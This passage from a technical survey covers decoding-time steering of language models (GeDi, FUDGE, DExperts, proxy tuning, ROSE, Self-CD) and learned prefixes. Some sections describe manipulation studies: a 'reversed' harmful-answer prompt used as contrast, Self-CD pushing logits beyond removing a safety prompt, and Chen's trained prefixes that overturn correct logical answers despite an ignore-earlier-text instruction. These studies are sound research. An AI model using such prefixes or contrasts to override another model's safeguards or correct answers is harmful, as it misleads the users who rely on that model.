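This is the same as adding ω log P(c | x, v) to the logit. As a simple example, we ignore the length correction and assume the text so far is neutral. If "wonderful" has a probability of 4% under the positive label and 1% under the negative one, choosing it gives the positive class a probability of 0.8. If the figures for "awful" are reversed, choosing it gives the positive class a probability of 0.2. With ω = 2, the odds of "wonderful" against "awful" rise by a factor of (0.8/0.2)² = 16.

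Comparing two labels also cancels the effect of features they share. Krause and colleagues trained their sentiment model on film reviews, where a word like "cinematic" is common under both labels, so the comparison raises its probability little. When they used the small model to write directly, it tended to turn other subjects into film reviews, but when they used it to guide GPT-2, it controlled the tone of book passages while keeping them book-like.

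GeDi's filter discards tokens with a low class probability as long as enough of the reweighted probability remains. It enforces the attribute and can remove a token that would have read well, whereas SWAI's candidate filter keeps tokens that fit the sentence.

GeDi's class probability describes the text up to and including the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead trained a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute a. They cut each training text at every position and gave each fragment the label of the whole. The formula is Bayes' rule again:

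P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) · P(a | x, v)

If the classifier were perfect and this method considered every token, it would sample exactly from the model's own distribution, conditioned on the text having the attribute. In practice, the classifier makes errors and FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

Yang and Klein tested this by giving GPT-2 Medium the first line of each of Shakespeare's closing couplets. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned model 21% and the unsteered model never. The automatic checker was strict, passing only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. In one case, with three syllables left and a rhyme for "fear" needed, the steered model wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. A fixed bonus for "clear" would have favoured the word just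 as much two syllables earlier, where the rhyme would have come too soon. Steering also reduced fluency, raising average perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9.

Reward-guided decoding replaces the class probability with a score r from a reward model, which rates how good a text is:

z′(v) = z(v) + β r(x, v)

IBM's *Steering Controls*, a guide to its steering software, lists reward-augmented decoding among its "output controls", which change how a program generates text from a model. FUDGE fits the same formula if r is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1. Both methods use a model to score unfinished text, even though a good opening can still lead to a bad answer.

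### Expert minus anti-expert: DExperts and proxy tuning

Two complete language models can also supply the shift. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one model on text with the wanted attribute, the expert, and another on text with the unwanted attribute, the anti-expert. With z⁺ and z⁻ for their logits,

z′(v) = z(v) + α(z⁺(v) − z⁻(v))

or, in terms of probabilities,

P′(v) ∝ P(v) · (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

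Anything the two models learned equally well, such as grammar, cancels out. But the ratio can be very large for a token to which both models give a low probability. Suppose the main model gives an out-of-place token a probability of 0.001%, the expert 0.1% and the anti-expert 0.0001%. The ratio is 1,000, and with α = 2 the token's weight becomes 0.00001 × 1,000² = 10. A sensible token with a probability of 50% and a ratio of 1 has a weight of 0.5. If these were the only two options, the program would pick the out-of-place token 95% of the time.

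A candidate filter prevents this. In the DExperts experiments, the program kept only the main model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability, and set all other logits to −∞ before adding the shift. This filter is stricter than SWAI's, which gives unlikely tokens no bonus but still lets the program sample them.

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings. Without steering, 52.0% of openings led to at least one toxic continuation, according to an automatic classifier. GeDi lowered this to 21.7% and DExperts to 12.8%. Perplexity rose from 25.45 to 60.03 with GeDi but only to 32.41 with DExperts. DExperts reduced toxicity just as well with much smaller experts, but perplexity rose to 38.20.

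Using only an anti-expert worked less well. On openings that normally led to negative text, the expert and anti-expert together produced positive continuations 36.4% of the time. Steering away from negative text with the anti-expert alone did so only 4.4% of the time.

Proxy tuning, from *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, uses the same formula with α = 1 to imitate fine-tuning. The expert is a small chat model, and the anti-expert is the same model before its chat training. The difference between their logits estimates how that training would change the logits of a larger model, which must share the small models' vocabulary. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter pair to steer the untuned Llama 2 70B, which on average closed 88% of the gap between it and Meta's chat version.

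| Llama 2 70B | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against a reference model on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True and informative answers to misleading questions | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Proxy tuning closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic, which is below its average. The words it boosted most were largely matters of style and caution, as in "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". The method is also limited because its output can be written as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), the small tuned model plus whatever the large model's size adds, and sometimes the added size doesn't help. On one programming test, a small code model scored 68.9% on its own, but a 13-billion-parameter model that it steered scored 65.7%.

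The shift can be large when the context requires it, unlike a small fixed bias. When the expert had learned to put four hash signs before the final answer to a maths problem, the steered models did so in more than 99.7% of their responses.

### Two prompts on the same model: ROSE and Self-CD

A model can also provide its own contrast if it processes the same request under two different prompts. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, used a normal system prompt that asks for safe answers and a reversed one that asks for harmful ones. ROSE subtracts part of the second set of logits from the first:

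z′(v) = z_safe(v) − α z_reversed(v)

Suppose a harmful request gives "Sure" a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of 1.5 under the safe prompt, and logits of 4 and 0 under the reversed one. With α = 0.5, the value used for generating text, the new logits are 0 for "Sure" and 1.5 for "Sorry", so the answer now begins with "Sorry".

The formula is also why α must stay below 1. Where both prompts give the same logits z, the result is (1 − α)z. At α = 0.5 the tokens keep their order, but above 1 the order reverses, so the least likely token ranks first. Zhong and colleagues found that performance dropped at α = 1.1.

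The reversed prompt may work only partly by revealing harmful answers. On CValues, a test of choosing safe responses, ROSE raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model from 68.80% to 72.49%. A nonsense prompt about a juggler achieved most of that gain, raising accuracy to 71.72%. On a second safety test, the reversed prompt gave a small improvement and the nonsense prompt gave none.

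Self-CD, from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, pushes the other way to reduce over-refusal. It compares a run that has a safety prompt with one that has none:

z′(v) = z_safe(v) − α(z_safe(v) − z_plain(v))

At α = 1, the new logits are those of the run without the safety prompt. Shi and colleagues recommend α = 2.5, which more than removes the safety prompt's effect and pushes the logits in the opposite direction. For example, if a user asks a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process, "Sure" might have a logit of 1 with the safety prompt and 2 without it, while "Sorry" has 2 with it and 1.5 without it. The new logits are then 3.5 for "Sure" and 0.75 for "Sorry". The weights on the two runs, 1 − α and α, add up to 1, so a token with the same logit in both runs keeps that logit.

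Both methods respond to the text, but each applies its contrast in the same direction to every request. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) therefore argues that a fixed contrast cannot both reduce over-refusal and preserve safety. Doing both would require identifying which requests are harmful before choosing whether to add or subtract the contrast.

### The cost of extra passes

| Method | Extra work per generated token | Measured generation time, relative to no steering |
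|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | One addition per listed token | – |
| SWAI | Looking up and ranking 100 scores | – |
| GeDi | Two passes through a smaller model | 1.6 times with GPT-2 XL |
| FUDGE | Small classifier applied to 200 candidates | – |
| Reward-guided decoding | Reward model applied to each candidate | – |
| DExperts | One pass through each of two models | 2.0 to 3.6 times with GPT-2 Large |
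| Proxy tuning | One pass through each of two models | About 2.4 times at 13B, 1.5 times at 70B |
| ROSE, Self-CD | A second pass through the main model | – |

GeDi needs only two passes because a language model produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. An ordinary classifier would have to run separately for every possible next token, which could take more than 20,000 runs per step. FUDGE avoids most of that work by limiting the candidate tokens and using a lightweight classifier.

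A helper model of fixed size adds proportionally less computation as the main model grows. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) estimates that contrasting a 65-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one adds only 3.25% to the computation. ROSE and Self-CD don't get this benefit because their second pass always uses the full model, but they avoid loading a second set of weights. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the memory needed for those extra weights as a drawback of standard contrastive decoding. Extra hardware can also reduce the delay. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models for proxy tuning in parallel on three graphics processors, it took about as long as running one tuned model.

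Shifting the logits only where it matters can also save computation. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies its contrast only at tokens where the model is uncertain. Proxy tuning changed the most likely token at only 13.5% to 24.6% of steps, depending on the task, and most often near the start of an answer. But stopping the shift after the first few tokens had limited success, because the untuned model tended to go back to repeating itself endlessly.

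## Learned prefixes: training vectors that the model attends to

A learned prefix does the job of a written instruction with trained vectors instead of words, and it has two main forms. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, in which the vectors take the place of token embeddings and the model processes them through all its layers like ordinary tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced prefix tuning, in which the developer trains the keys and values at every layer directly, so the model computes nothing at those positions. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a prefix of ten positions has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 trained numbers in prompt tuning. In prefix tuning it has 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520, about 0.14% of the model's size.

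Prefix tuning can do everything that prompt tuning can, because a developer could set its keys and values to whatever the model would have computed from the trained embeddings. The extra freedom helped on GPT-2 Medium. When Li and Liang had the model turn restaurant data into sentences, prefix tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, and ten trained embeddings scored 62.2. The model may have been too small for prompt tuning. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew, matching it at 11 billion parameters on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. At that size, even a single trained vector worked well.

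### How training works

Training requires pairs of an input x and a target output y. The program puts the prefix in front of x, runs the model on the whole sequence, and adds up how surprising each target token was:

loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | prefix, x, earlier target tokens)

Backpropagation then computes how the loss would change with each number in the prefix. The gradient passes through the model's layers, because the prefix affects the output only through them, but the program updates only the prefix, not the model's weights. It repeats this with new examples until the loss on held-out examples stops improving. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 updates with 32 examples each. The same procedure produces a safety prefix when the target outputs are refusals.

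Li and Liang found that with few training examples, prefix tuning gave poor and erratic results when the vectors started at random values. Starting from the model's activations for real words worked much better, even when the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant". Updating the prefix directly also made training unstable, so they used an auxiliary network to generate it from a smaller matrix and discarded the network after training.

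Besides saving storage, freezing the model's weights lets one copy serve many users with different prefixes in the same batch. It may also reduce overfitting. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia and tested on six new question sets. On questions about school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3, but full fine-tuning was slightly better on two of the other sets.

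### What a prefix does inside one attention head

Take one attention head and a single prefix vector with key k₀ and value v₀. Without the prefix, the head's output is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / S, where S = Σ aⱼ is the total weight of the context. The prefix has weight a₀ = exp(q·k₀ / √d) and adds one term to each sum:

o′ = (Σ aⱼvⱼ + a₀v₀) / (S + a₀)

Since Σ aⱼvⱼ equals S·o, this becomes

o′ = (1 − a)o + a v₀, where a = a₀ / (S + a₀)

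Here a is the share of the head's attention that goes to the prefix. The head's new output is 1 − a times its old output plus a times the prefix value.

Suppose every position gets the same attention score. A prefix vector then takes 10% of the attention in front of nine tokens and 1% in front of 99. If the output without the prefix is (2, 0) and the prefix's value vector is (0, 10), the new output is (1.8, 1.0) for the short text and (1.98, 0.1) for the long one.

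Training can raise a prefix's attention score above those of the context tokens by shaping its key to match the queries it will be compared with. If the prefix scores 2.4 higher than each of 99 context tokens, it gets about 11 times the weight of each one, which restores its 10% share of the attention.

With several prefix vectors, the head mixes in a weighted average of their values, so both the direction and the size of the push can vary with the query. In practice, the direction seems to vary little. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found that attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suspect that this is because, in their version, one trained vector has to supply both a key that attracts attention and a value that pushes the right way, and these two requirements conflict. That explanation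 is in some tension with *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024), which attributes much of the method's success to structure that the auxiliary network makes the keys and values share.

### The limit in one layer

Petrov and colleagues also used the formula to show that a prefix in a layer cannot change the ratio of attention between content tokens in that layer. Adding a₀ to the denominator multiplies the attention to every content token by the same factor, 1 − a. Suppose that "tomato" attends to "salad" with weight 6 and to "the" with weight 3, which gives shares of 67% and 33%. A prefix with weight 1 changes these to 60% and 30% and takes 10% itself. The ratio stays at 2 to 1, just as raising the logit of "Sorry" left the ratio between "Sure" and "Here" unchanged. Fine-tuning can reverse the ratio because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys.

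To test whether this matters, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After full fine-tuning, it could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a one-vector prefix instead of fine-tuning, it never sorted the digits in descending order correctly. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

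Prefixes did much better when the original training had covered the necessary skills:

| Task for the prefix | What the model had learned before | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order | Ascending order only | 0% |
| Sort in descending order | Four tasks, including this one | 90% |
| Sort in ascending order, then add 1 to each digit | Each half as a separate task | 93% |
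| Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | Sorting and adding only | 1% |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the weights, reached 92% on the counting task in a four-layer model. A prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%, so its failure was not due to having too few parameters for the task.

On this account, a prefix mostly selects among skills that the model already has. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and prompting as conditioning that predictor. It follows that no prompt can adapt the model to some target tasks, which require changing its weights. Those tasks are hard to identify for a large model because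 its training data covers so much. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their toy results generalize.

Other proofs seem to contradict the limit. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs transformers that can approximate any function in a broad class, given a suitable prompt, though it also identifies cases where prompt tuning fails on a given pretrained network. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result even for a single attention layer with random weights. The prefix makes the layer perform kernel regression. Each prefix vector works like a stored example, and attention averages the examples' answers, giving most weight to the examples nearest the query.

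These results are compatible with the limit because the prefix itself contains the function, so the model never has to change how content tokens attend to one another. However, the prefix may need to be long or have very large entries. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), which discusses a related construction, also notes that proving such a prefix exists does not show that training could find it.

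### What depth changes

A prefix can change relative attention in the layers above. Its value is now part of the activations that enter the next layer, and so part of the queries and keys there. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let tᵢ and tⱼ be the first layer's old outputs at two positions, μ the prefix value, and H the product of the next layer's query and key matrices. If the prefix takes the same share a at both positions, the score that position i gives to position j is, up to a constant factor,

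a² μᵀHμ + a(1 − a) tᵢᵀHμ + a(1 − a) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − a)² tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The first two terms are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them. The third differs between tokens, so it can change which tokens get the most attention. Suppose that a is 0.5, that the old scores tᵢᵀHtⱼ were 2 for "salad" and 1 for "the", and that μᵀHtⱼ is 0 for "salad" and 4 for "the". The parts of the new scores that differ between tokens are then 0.5 for "salad" and 1.25 for "the", so "the" now gets more attention than "salad".

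But the third term does not depend on which token is attending. The prefix can make "the" more prominent for every token, but it cannot directly make "tomato" attend more to "salad" and "soup" attend more to "spoon". Fine-tuning can do this because it changes H. The layers of a real model also contain MLPs, which allow more complicated effects.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, doubt that the one-layer limit explains why prefix tuning is weak in modern models. In their experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of deep models considerably but still did worse than LoRA with a similar number of trained parameters. They attribute this to the prefix and the input competing for attention. A long prefix leaves less attention for the input, while a long input weakens the prefix's effect, especially when models write long chains of reasoning.

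They take the trained part out of the softmax and add it to the head's output as a separate term, so that it no longer competes with the context. Across six tests with few training examples, this version beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points. The result fits their explanation, but the new term also uses a more flexible trained matrix, which could account for some of the gain.

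### Prefixes that overturn correct logical answers

Chen (2026) used prompt tuning in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* to see how easily a prefix could make a model abandon a correct answer. The questions were syllogisms, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". The model had to judge either whether the conclusion must follow (validity) or whether all three statements could be true together (satisfiability). The questions covered 256 logical forms, each in four wordings, and a program computed the correct answers.

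Each prefix had 8 or 16 vectors and received only 100 training updates. It was trained to change the model's answer from "valid" to "invalid", or from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". No extra premise could justify either change, because adding premises cannot make a valid inference invalid or contradictory statements consistent. The prompt also told the model to ignore any text before the instructions.

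The flip rate is the share of targeted questions that the model answered correctly without the prefix and changed to the target answer with it. These are the averages on logical forms that the prefixes had not met in training:

| Model | Change | New wording | Rephrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Valid to invalid | 73.6% | 72.0% |
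| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 39.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Valid to invalid | 56.2% | 54.4% |

Random vectors of the same length and overall size flipped far fewer answers. In the validity tests on Gemma, they flipped at most 0.5% of answers under new wordings and rephrased prompts. Chen also drew 1,000 random prefixes for Qwen3.6 and kept the best 20, which flipped an average of 2.3% of "unsatisfiable" answers and 13.9% of "valid" ones on new forms. Short neutral phrases flipped no answers.

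Each of these tests covers only six targeted logical forms, so the exact rates are uncertain. When Chen divided the forms differently, Gemma's flip rate for validity rose from 61% to between 91% and 99%. But trained prefixes outperformed random ones by at least 37 percentage points in all 16 comparisons across four divisions of the data.

The prefixes mainly made the models more likely to give one answer, rather than teaching them a new logic. With a prefix, Qwen3.6 gave the target answer to 96–99% of all the questions it had originally answered correctly. Adding 2 to the target answer's score, with no prefix, flipped 75.0% of "unsatisfiable" answers and 78.3% of "valid" ones. Prefixes trained for one task also had little effect on the other, flipping at most about 12% of answers.

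Even so, a fixed logit bias on one token could not have reproduced the prefixes' effect. In many of the tests, the letters A and B swapped meanings from question to question, and the prefix favored whichever letter stood for the target answer. The score bonus worked only because the experimenter knew which letter that was each time. The prefixes' effect was also less uniform than a constant bonus. One constant shift per prefix predicted Gemma's final scores fairly well, but for both Qwen models it did worse than guessing the average.

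Shuffling the vectors within a trained prefix showed another difference between models. The table gives the average change in the target answer's score relative to the correct answer's. The units are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Trained prefix | Same vectors, shuffled | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.58 | 4.04 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.43 | 16.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.28 | 1.34 | 0.21 |

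Reordering the prefix vectors hardly changed their effect on Qwen3-8B but removed almost all of it on Gemma. In prompt tuning, the model processes the vectors as a sequence, so later ones can attend to earlier ones, and Gemma's prefixes may have depended on this.

Chen then looked for the effect inside the models by copying late-layer activations from a run without the prefix into a run with it. Copying them at every position in the written prompt removed 74% to 82% of the score change. Copying them only at the syllogism's positions removed almost none, so by that layer the change lay mostly outside the model's representation of the premises.

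### Reading a prefix and moving it to another model

Trained embeddings have the same format as word embeddings, so researchers can try to interpret them by looking up the nearest words. Lester and colleagues found that the nearest words to a single vector often formed a sensible group, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prefixes trained on yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature and science, had many neighbours like "science" and "technology". However, the nearest words made no sense when read in order.

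*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing the prefix's vectors with the nearest words loses all of the improvement. In a search for prompts made of real words, the best five-word prompt for classifying film reviews was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. Rewarding more natural text lowered accuracy to 71% and produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is no easier to understand. These experiments used small, old models.

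A model trained to translate prefixes into text does better. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained thousands of prefixes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then taught a copy of the model to translate each one into a description of its task. For a prefix that sorted sentences by musical instrument, the translator wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum" and added three instruments that were not categories. On classification tasks, it recovered 80% of the category names. The translations kept an average of 32% of the original prefixes' performance when used as written prompts.

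The translator learned from descriptions of what each prefix was supposed to do, so it could describe a prefix's purpose correctly but miss a side effect, such as a general preference for one answer. A developer would still need behavioural tests like Chen's to find such a side effect.

A prefix is difficult to move to another model because each model learns its own embedding space, so the same numbers can have a different effect in each. The sizes also have to match. A vector with 4,096 entries only fits a model that uses vectors of that size, and prefix tuning also requires the same number of layers. Chen trained separate prefixes for each of the three models and never moved one between them. A developer who changes models can reuse the training examples but will probably have to train the prefix again. A translation of the prefix into words would work as input to any model, but it loses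 about two-thirds of the prefix's performance even on the original model.

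## How far one method can reproduce another

### A vector at the last layer is a fixed logit bias

The unembedding multiplies the residual stream h by a matrix W. If a program adds a constant vector v to h just before this step, the logits become

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

The term Wv doesn't depend on h. It adds the same number to a given token's logit at every step, so it is a fixed logit bias.

Adding a vector v cannot reproduce most logit biases. In Llama 2 7B, v has 4,096 entries but the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so most lists of 32,000 biases do not equal Wv for any v. For example, a logit bias can raise only the logit of "Sorry", but a vector that raises it also raises the logits of other tokens whose rows in W point in a similar direction.

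The identity is exact only if the program adds v after the final normalisation. Suppose that normalisation divides an activation by its length, and that the two entries of the result are the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry". The activations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) then both give logits of 0.6 and 0.8. Adding v = (0, 1) before normalisation changes these to 0.51 and 0.86 for the longer activation, and to 0.21 and 0.98 for the shorter one. The same vector therefore increases the lead of "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.34 for the longer activation and to 0.77 for the shorter one.

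In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a last-layer vector that behaved much like a bias on one word. They froze the model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. When they multiplied the vector by W, leaving out the final normalisation, the best-aligned token was "To". They added the vector at every step, but it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer, because the same bias has little effect when a token's logit is very low.

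Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The same pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B with the word "Step". Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" beat the vector, plausibly because the vector kept disturbing later tokens.

### Where the dependence on context comes from

A vector added at an earlier layer stays in the residual sum, so it still contributes Wv. It also changes what the later layers compute. Leaving aside the final normalisation,

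change in logits = Wv + W × (change in the later layers' outputs)

Wv is a fixed bias, while the other term varies with the text. According to *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the tokens nearest to a steering vector often include words related to its concept, so Wv alone can favour such words.

The part of a vector's effect that varies with context also matters. Sinii and colleagues measured the average shift that each trained vector caused at the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The shifts from vectors at earlier layers were similar to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but much less similar to the last-layer vector's shift (about 0.21). Even a vector with only one layer after it behaved differently from a bias towards "To". In one place it favoured "calculations" over "solution", and in another it favoured starting a Python comment over continuing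 the sentence. Most of this effect came from the last layer's MLP and the direct path to the logits, and attention changed little.

Arithmetic partly explains why attention plays a small role in steering. Suppose steering adds the same vector v to the activations at every position. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, every key changes by the same amount, which adds the same number to all of a given query's attention scores, and the softmax cancels it. Every value also changes by the same amount, and because the attention weights sum to 1, the head's output shifts by that amount whatever the weights are. Only the change in the query can redirect attention. Consistent with this, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that freezing all attention scores while steering with refusal vectors reduced performance by only 8.83% across three model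 families.

A context-dependent logit shift can in principle reproduce the output of any other method. Let z be the plain model's logits for some text, and z* the logits of the same model with a steering vector, a prefix or an extra prompt. Adding z* − z to the plain logits gives z*, and so the same next-token probabilities. But finding z* requires running the steered model, so the logit shift saves no computation. Proxy tuning is useful because it estimates such a difference with smaller models. A fixed logit bias adds the same numbers for every text, so it can match z* − z only when that difference hardly changes from one text to another.

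### What remains when the intervention stops

Once steering stops, a logit shift can affect later tokens only through the text already generated. A vector added after the last layer has the same limitation, because the model has already computed every key and value by then. A vector added at a middle layer also leaves changed keys and values in the cache, so a steered run and an unsteered run with identical text can continue differently.

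To separate the two routes, an experimenter could keep the steered text, recompute its cache without steering and let the model continue. If the behaviour disappeared, that would show the changed cache had been sustaining it.

The method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains a vector and its strength together, then adds the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. According to the paper, this works mainly by implicitly editing the key-value cache. The table compares this method with a vector trained the same way but added at every token. Scores are AxBench's combined grade, from 0 to 2. The long prompts are maths problems with worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in total.

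| Model | AxBench: every token | AxBench: four tokens | AxBench: written prompt | Long prompts: every token | Long prompts: four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.769 | 0.803 | 0.698 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.886 | 0.905 | 1.075 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.982 | 1.102 | 1.060 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

On AxBench's short prompts, steering four tokens worked better than steering every token. On long prompts, this was true only for the largest model. Four tokens tend to receive a smaller share of attention in a long text, which may explain the worse results on the Gemma models. On Qwen, the four-token vector had the advantage of damaging text quality less. According to the paper, a vector made for steering every token can't simply be reused on a few prompt tokens, because the best direction is different for each use.

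Cache methods can also add entries instead of changing existing ones. *Memory Inception* (2026) computes keys and values from a piece of text and inserts them into the cache, where later tokens can attend to them as they would to a learned prefix.

A learned prefix can reproduce any fixed written prompt of the same length and in the same position, because its vectors can equal the embeddings of the prompt's words. The reverse usually isn't true, since few of the vectors a prefix can use correspond to words.

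### Matching an added prompt token

A prompt adds positions that the model can attend to, while steering changes the activations at existing positions. Zhu and Zhu proved that, within one attention head, changing the activation of one existing token can produce exactly the same output as adding a prompt token.

The proof works with the two sums in the attention formula. Let the last token of the request have attention weight aₙ and value vₙ, and let the added prompt token have weight aₚ and value vₚ. Together they contribute aₙ + aₚ to the total weight and aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ to the weighted sum of values. One steered token contributes the same if it has

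weight aₙ + aₚ and value (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

For example, suppose the last token has weight 1 and value (2, 0), the prompt token has weight 3 and value (0, 4), and the rest of the context has total weight 6 and average value (1, 1). The head's output is then (0.8, 1.8). If the prompt token is removed, steering the last token to weight 4 and value (0.5, 3) gives the same output.

A single displacement r of the last token's activation has to set both the weight and the value. Zhu and Zhu use

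r = [aₚ / (aₙ + aₚ)] (hₚ − hₙ) + cz

where hₙ and hₚ are the activations of the last token and the prompt token. The difference between them moves the value to the required average. The direction z changes the token's attention score without changing its value, so the multiplier c can correct the weight. The theorem requires such a direction to exist. This is a mild condition for one head. In Llama 2 7B, each head compresses 4,096 entries into a value of 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

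The other conditions are more restrictive. The theorem covers one head in one layer, leaves out normalisation and position encoding, and holds the query and the rest of the context fixed. During generation, however, each new token has a new query. The match still holds if the change in the query is orthogonal to both the difference between the two tokens' original keys and the change that r makes to the steered token's key. Otherwise, the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match holds.

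In the example, suppose the next query gives the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 3 and changes nothing else. The output with the prompt token becomes (1, 1.25), but the steered output stays at (0.8, 1.8).

Each extra prompt or steered token can add a direction in which the query must not move. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention computation with normalisation and position encoding. The error was very small where the theory predicted a match, grew with distance from the predicted match, and tended to be larger with more tokens. A long system prompt should therefore be much harder to copy than a single word.

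A real layer has many heads, and the same displacement enters all of them. An appendix gives an example with two heads in which the prompt brings both outputs to −0.42. Either head can be matched separately, but no single displacement matches both, because any that makes the two outputs equal and negative leaves them above −0.37. In other cases the heads' errors can cancel when the layer combines their outputs. Steering one layer also changes the queries and context in later layers. The theorem holds these fixed, so it doesn't establish a match across the whole model.

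The displacement depends on the prompt and the request, so it isn't a reusable steering vector. When Zhu and Zhu solved for the best displacement across all heads, it had a positive cosine similarity with the ordinary difference-of-means vector for safety, which their appendix describes as partial alignment. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try brief steering but doesn't predict how well it will work.

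### Steering one token or five

If one steered token has to replace many, it usually needs a stronger push. Zhu and Zhu compared adding λr at a set of positions S with adding βr at only one of them, j. When the added vector barely changes the attention weights, the outputs of the head nearly match at

β = λ Σ aᵢ / aⱼ

where the sum runs over all positions in S. If 128 positions have equal weights, one position needs 128 times the strength. If two positions have 25% and 75% of the attention, steering only the first needs four times the strength. Among the strengths they tested in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted one gave the closest match on average. A close match is not necessarily the goal, however, because it may also copy the damage that full steering does.

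For their test of behaviour, they applied ordinary difference-of-means vectors from the final prompt token onwards, for one token, five tokens or the whole answer. They used Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, with plain addition and with COAST, a method that sets the angle between the activation and the steering direction without changing the activation's length. The five tasks were:

- resisting harmful requests from the HarmBench collection
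- writing with positive sentiment
- writing politely
- ending a maths solution with the answer in a box
- ending a maths solution with the answer in plain text

They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro for the first three tasks and with the accuracy of the maths answers for the other two.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering, with a smaller loss of ability. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but reduced ability somewhat more. Full steering still gave the most control in some settings. In the safety test on OLMo 3 7B, stronger steering partly made up for steering fewer tokens. Raising the strength of full steering added little safety and substantially lowered the MMLU-Pro score.

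Written prompts performed well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the plain-text instruction had to counteract the models' existing tendency to box mathematical answers.

These comparisons favour brief steering in some ways. The prompts were one or two short sentences, and a more detailed safety prompt might have done better. The strengths tested for plain addition increased by factors of ten, from 0.01 to 10 times the average activation length, so the best strength for full steering could have fallen between two tested values. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so it couldn't measure how often the model refused harmless ones.

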